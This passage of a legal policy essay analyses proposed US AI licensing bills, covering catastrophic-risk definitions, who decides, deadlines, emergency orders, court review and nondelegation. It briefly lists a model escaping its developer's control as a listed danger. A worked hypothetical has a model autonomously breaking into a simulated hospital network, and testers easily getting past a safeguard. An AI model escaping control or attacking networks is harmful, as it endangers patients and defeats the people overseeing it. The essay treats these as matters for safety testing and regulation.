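Under the July text, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge could check a refusal against this definition, and officials could not block a release because they disliked the model's politics.

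The definition excludes information already available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This helps the government under the First Amendment, because officials could not block a model merely for repeating a textbook. The exclusion would have only partly helped Anthropic in June. It would have covered software flaws that somebody had already published, but Anthropic's point that rival models could find the same flaws would not have qualified them, because the other source cannot be an AI model.

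The July text also asks the independent testers to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a much looser standard. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $500 billion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance for a new model, so the result would depend on a guess.

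The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. If so, a law requiring developers to prove safety would let officials refuse almost any release. A statute would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it required officials to show that a model had a particular dangerous ability, using a test they had already described in public.

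### Who decides?

Naming the decision-maker in the statute prevents disputes like the one Anthropic won over which Pentagon official should have assessed its risk. It also gives developers an agency to sue, which they may not have if White House staff decide.

The July text creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the testers. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could not have the executive branch's last word on whether a patent was valid, so the Secretary would have to be able to review the Under Secretary's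 refusals.

FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent testing organisations, which can give evidence, but a private group should not decide alone whether its competitor or customer may release a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers.

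Congress could also limit political pressure on the decision-maker. If a statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing, the APA bars outsiders from privately lobbying the officials who decide. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit applied this ban to the President and his staff. Environmental groups had alleged that the White House pressed committee members to exempt timber sales in Oregon from the Endangered Species Act. The same rule would have made private talks with the White House about an AI model much riskier for the government. A full hearing can be slow, so Congress might prefer to adopt only the ban on private contacts.

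### What happens when time runs out?

The FDA's missed deadlines show why a time limit needs a default outcome. If the developer could release its model on day 31 unless officials had already blocked it, they could not block a model by ignoring the application. That would answer part of the prior-restraint objection.

But the government might then lose control of a dangerous model because its testers were busy. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release requirement is effective only to the extent that the regulator has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. Congress could allow one short extension if officials explained in writing what they still had to test. After that, they would have to approve the model, refuse it with reasons or issue an emergency order.

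### Notice, emergencies and secret evidence

A developer without customers may have no constitutional right to a hearing, but Congress can give it one. Congress could also require officials to approve a release unless they find a danger listed in the statute. Without such a finding, the developer would have a legal claim to approval, which courts usually treat as property. Either way, officials should have to disclose the unclassified evidence and read the developer's written reply before they refuse to approve an unreleased model.

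Emergency orders need separate rules. SAFE's sponsors described a power to act when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). FRONTIER's July wording defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Officials could therefore read the emergency power as covering any model with a catastrophic risk. Congress could prevent this by requiring evidence that the harm itself would probably happen before the ordinary review could finish.

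An emergency order should also expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless officials have heard from the developer and made a fuller decision. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, violating an emergency order under the July text could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges. Few companies would risk that just to test whether an order was valid.

SAFE's timetable is also a problem. The Commerce Secretary could use the law's strongest power, stopping models, almost immediately, but most of the law, including most of its safety requirements, would not take effect for 18 months. Congress could reduce the problem by making the rules on notice, expiry and appeals take effect on the same day as the emergency power.

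Congress could address secret evidence by requiring the unclassified summaries and security-cleared lawyers that the Ninth Circuit discussed in *Al Haramain*. It could take the standard for a fair summary from the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which lets a judge in a criminal trial replace classified evidence with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence.

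### How quickly can a court rule?

Congress can send appeals directly to one court and require it to expedite them. The TikTok law did the first, giving the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges. TikTok sued in May 2024, and the court ruled that December. Seven months was workable because the ban had not yet taken effect, but a developer with a blocked model would need a decision within weeks.

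Congress must also decide whether the developer or the regulator has to go to court. In an ordinary APA case, the developer sues and has to show that officials made a mistake. If judges treat a release licence like film censorship, the government will have to bring the case and prove that its refusal was justified. Congress could prepare for this by letting a developer object in a short letter and then requiring the regulator to ask a court to uphold the refusal. The National Labor Relations Board already has to ask an appeals court to enforce its orders against employers and unions. Requiring this of the regulator would add little burden when the government's case is strong, and it would protect the statute if judges applied the film censorship rule.

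### How vague can Congress be?

Only Congress can make federal laws, and the *nondelegation doctrine* limits how much of that power it can hand to officials. Congress must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow, as in *Touby*, the emergency drug case. The Supreme Court has struck down delegations to the executive on this ground only in 1935. One of the 1935 cases, *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, is a warning for anyone drafting an AI veto, because Congress had let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but had not specified when he should.

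The current approach comes from *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Consumers' Research, a conservative group, argued that this gave the commission an unlimited power to tax. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear what policy an agency should pursue and where its power ends. The word "sufficient" met that requirement without a numerical cap, because the commission could not collect more than the subsidies needed, and other parts of the law described which services qualified.

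Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought Congress had to set the tax rate or at least a limit. If more justices adopted his stricter approach, an AI law could still survive because it would not raise a tax. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the doctrine has a smaller role in national security and foreign policy.

FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk would almost certainly meet Kagan's test. A power to block any "unacceptably dangerous" model probably would too, especially if the rest of the statute specified which dangers mattered. A law that let the Secretary block any model for any reason would look much more like *Panama Refining*.

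In *Consumers' Research*, a private company helped run the subsidy programme and calculated how much money it needed. The Court accepted this because the commission supervised the company and kept the final decision. An AI regulator could likewise rely on an independent tester's report, as long as an official really decided whether to block the model.

The First Amendment is a more serious limit on vague wording. Congress can let the Federal Communications Commission award broadcasting licences in the "public interest", but it could not safely let an official apply that standard to decide which chatbots Americans may use.

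### A refusal from filing to appeal

Suppose Congress passes a law with all these features. The regulator publishes a rule barring general release of any model that takes over a standard simulated hospital network, without human help, in more than 25% of attempts. On 1 March a developer files for approval of a new model, and the filing starts the 30-day clock.

By 10 March the model has succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. Officials send the developer the results without the secret test questions, along with an unclassified summary of intelligence about threats to hospitals. The developer adds a safeguard and asks for another test, in which the model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. The developer replies that this could easily be luck, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 25% would succeed six or more times in about 38% of such tests.

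That is a good objection, so officials run 80 more attempts. The model succeeds in 31 of them, bringing the total to 37 out of 100. A model with a true success rate of 25% would have less than a 1% chance of doing that well. Officials also try blocking all hacking requests from ordinary users, but testers easily get around the block. On 31 March the regulator refuses general release in writing, explains why the narrower measure failed, and lets 50 hospital security teams use the model.

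The developer objects on 2 April. The government files the case in the D.C. Circuit on 7 April, and the law requires the judges to rule within 45 days, by 22 May. The developer can't plausibly argue that officials lacked authority or hid the evidence. Its arbitrary-and-capricious claim is weak because the regulator answered its statistical objection and considered a narrower limit. The First Amendment claim is the most serious, since ordinary users have also lost the model's help with harmless tasks. The government would probably still win, because the test measures the model's ability to break into networks and officials tried to separate that ability from its other abilities.

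A few changes to the facts would reverse the result. If officials had run the extra 80 attempts only after the case began, they would need to issue a new decision to rely on those attempts. If a White House aide had privately asked the regulator to refuse the model, the developer could seek to overturn the decision under the ban on private contacts. And if officials had missed the deadline without extending it, the developer could have released the model on 1 April.

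Even this fast process would keep the model off the general market for almost two months after the refusal. The developer might do better to improve the safeguard and refile, so the law should also set a shorter deadline for retesting a repaired model.

### Should Congress license models at all?

Amodei wants a federal power to block unsafe models, with protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein has called for public standards and a settled process, and Mark and Scher support licensing with procedures that protect developers. These positions are fairly compatible, because a process that protects developers from favouritism also gives the government a better record to defend in court.

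Writers for the Cato Institute are more sceptical. A good statute could answer Londoño's complaints about missing test results and standards, but not his objection to making companies ask permission. A statute that required an official's approval for every release could also make favouritism worse. The institute has also flagged free expression as a subject for further study in the long draft bill that became FRONTIER.

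Supporters of regulation disagree about how far it should go. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* called the July bill unusually promising. Hashim and colleagues prefer SAFE, partly because it would let the regulator limit how fast models' capabilities grow, but they think 18 months is far too long to wait. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had a separate draft in September that would combine a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas none of the three December proposals would override stronger state rules.

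A narrow power to stop models with a demonstrated dangerous ability seems easier to justify than a power to approve every advanced release, because testers can sometimes show that a model breaks into networks but cannot yet show that a model is safe. The main drawback of a narrow power is that officials may discover a danger only after people have downloaded the weights. That is a good reason to require testing before release, even if most models do not need formal approval.

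In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Any law that replaced a one-day letter with evidence, deadlines and appeals could have that effect, so the criticism alone is not decisive. But if Congress added such a procedure without closing the old route, officials could keep sending export-control letters that are exempt from APA review. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to block a model's domestic release, or apply the same protections to export controls on AI models.
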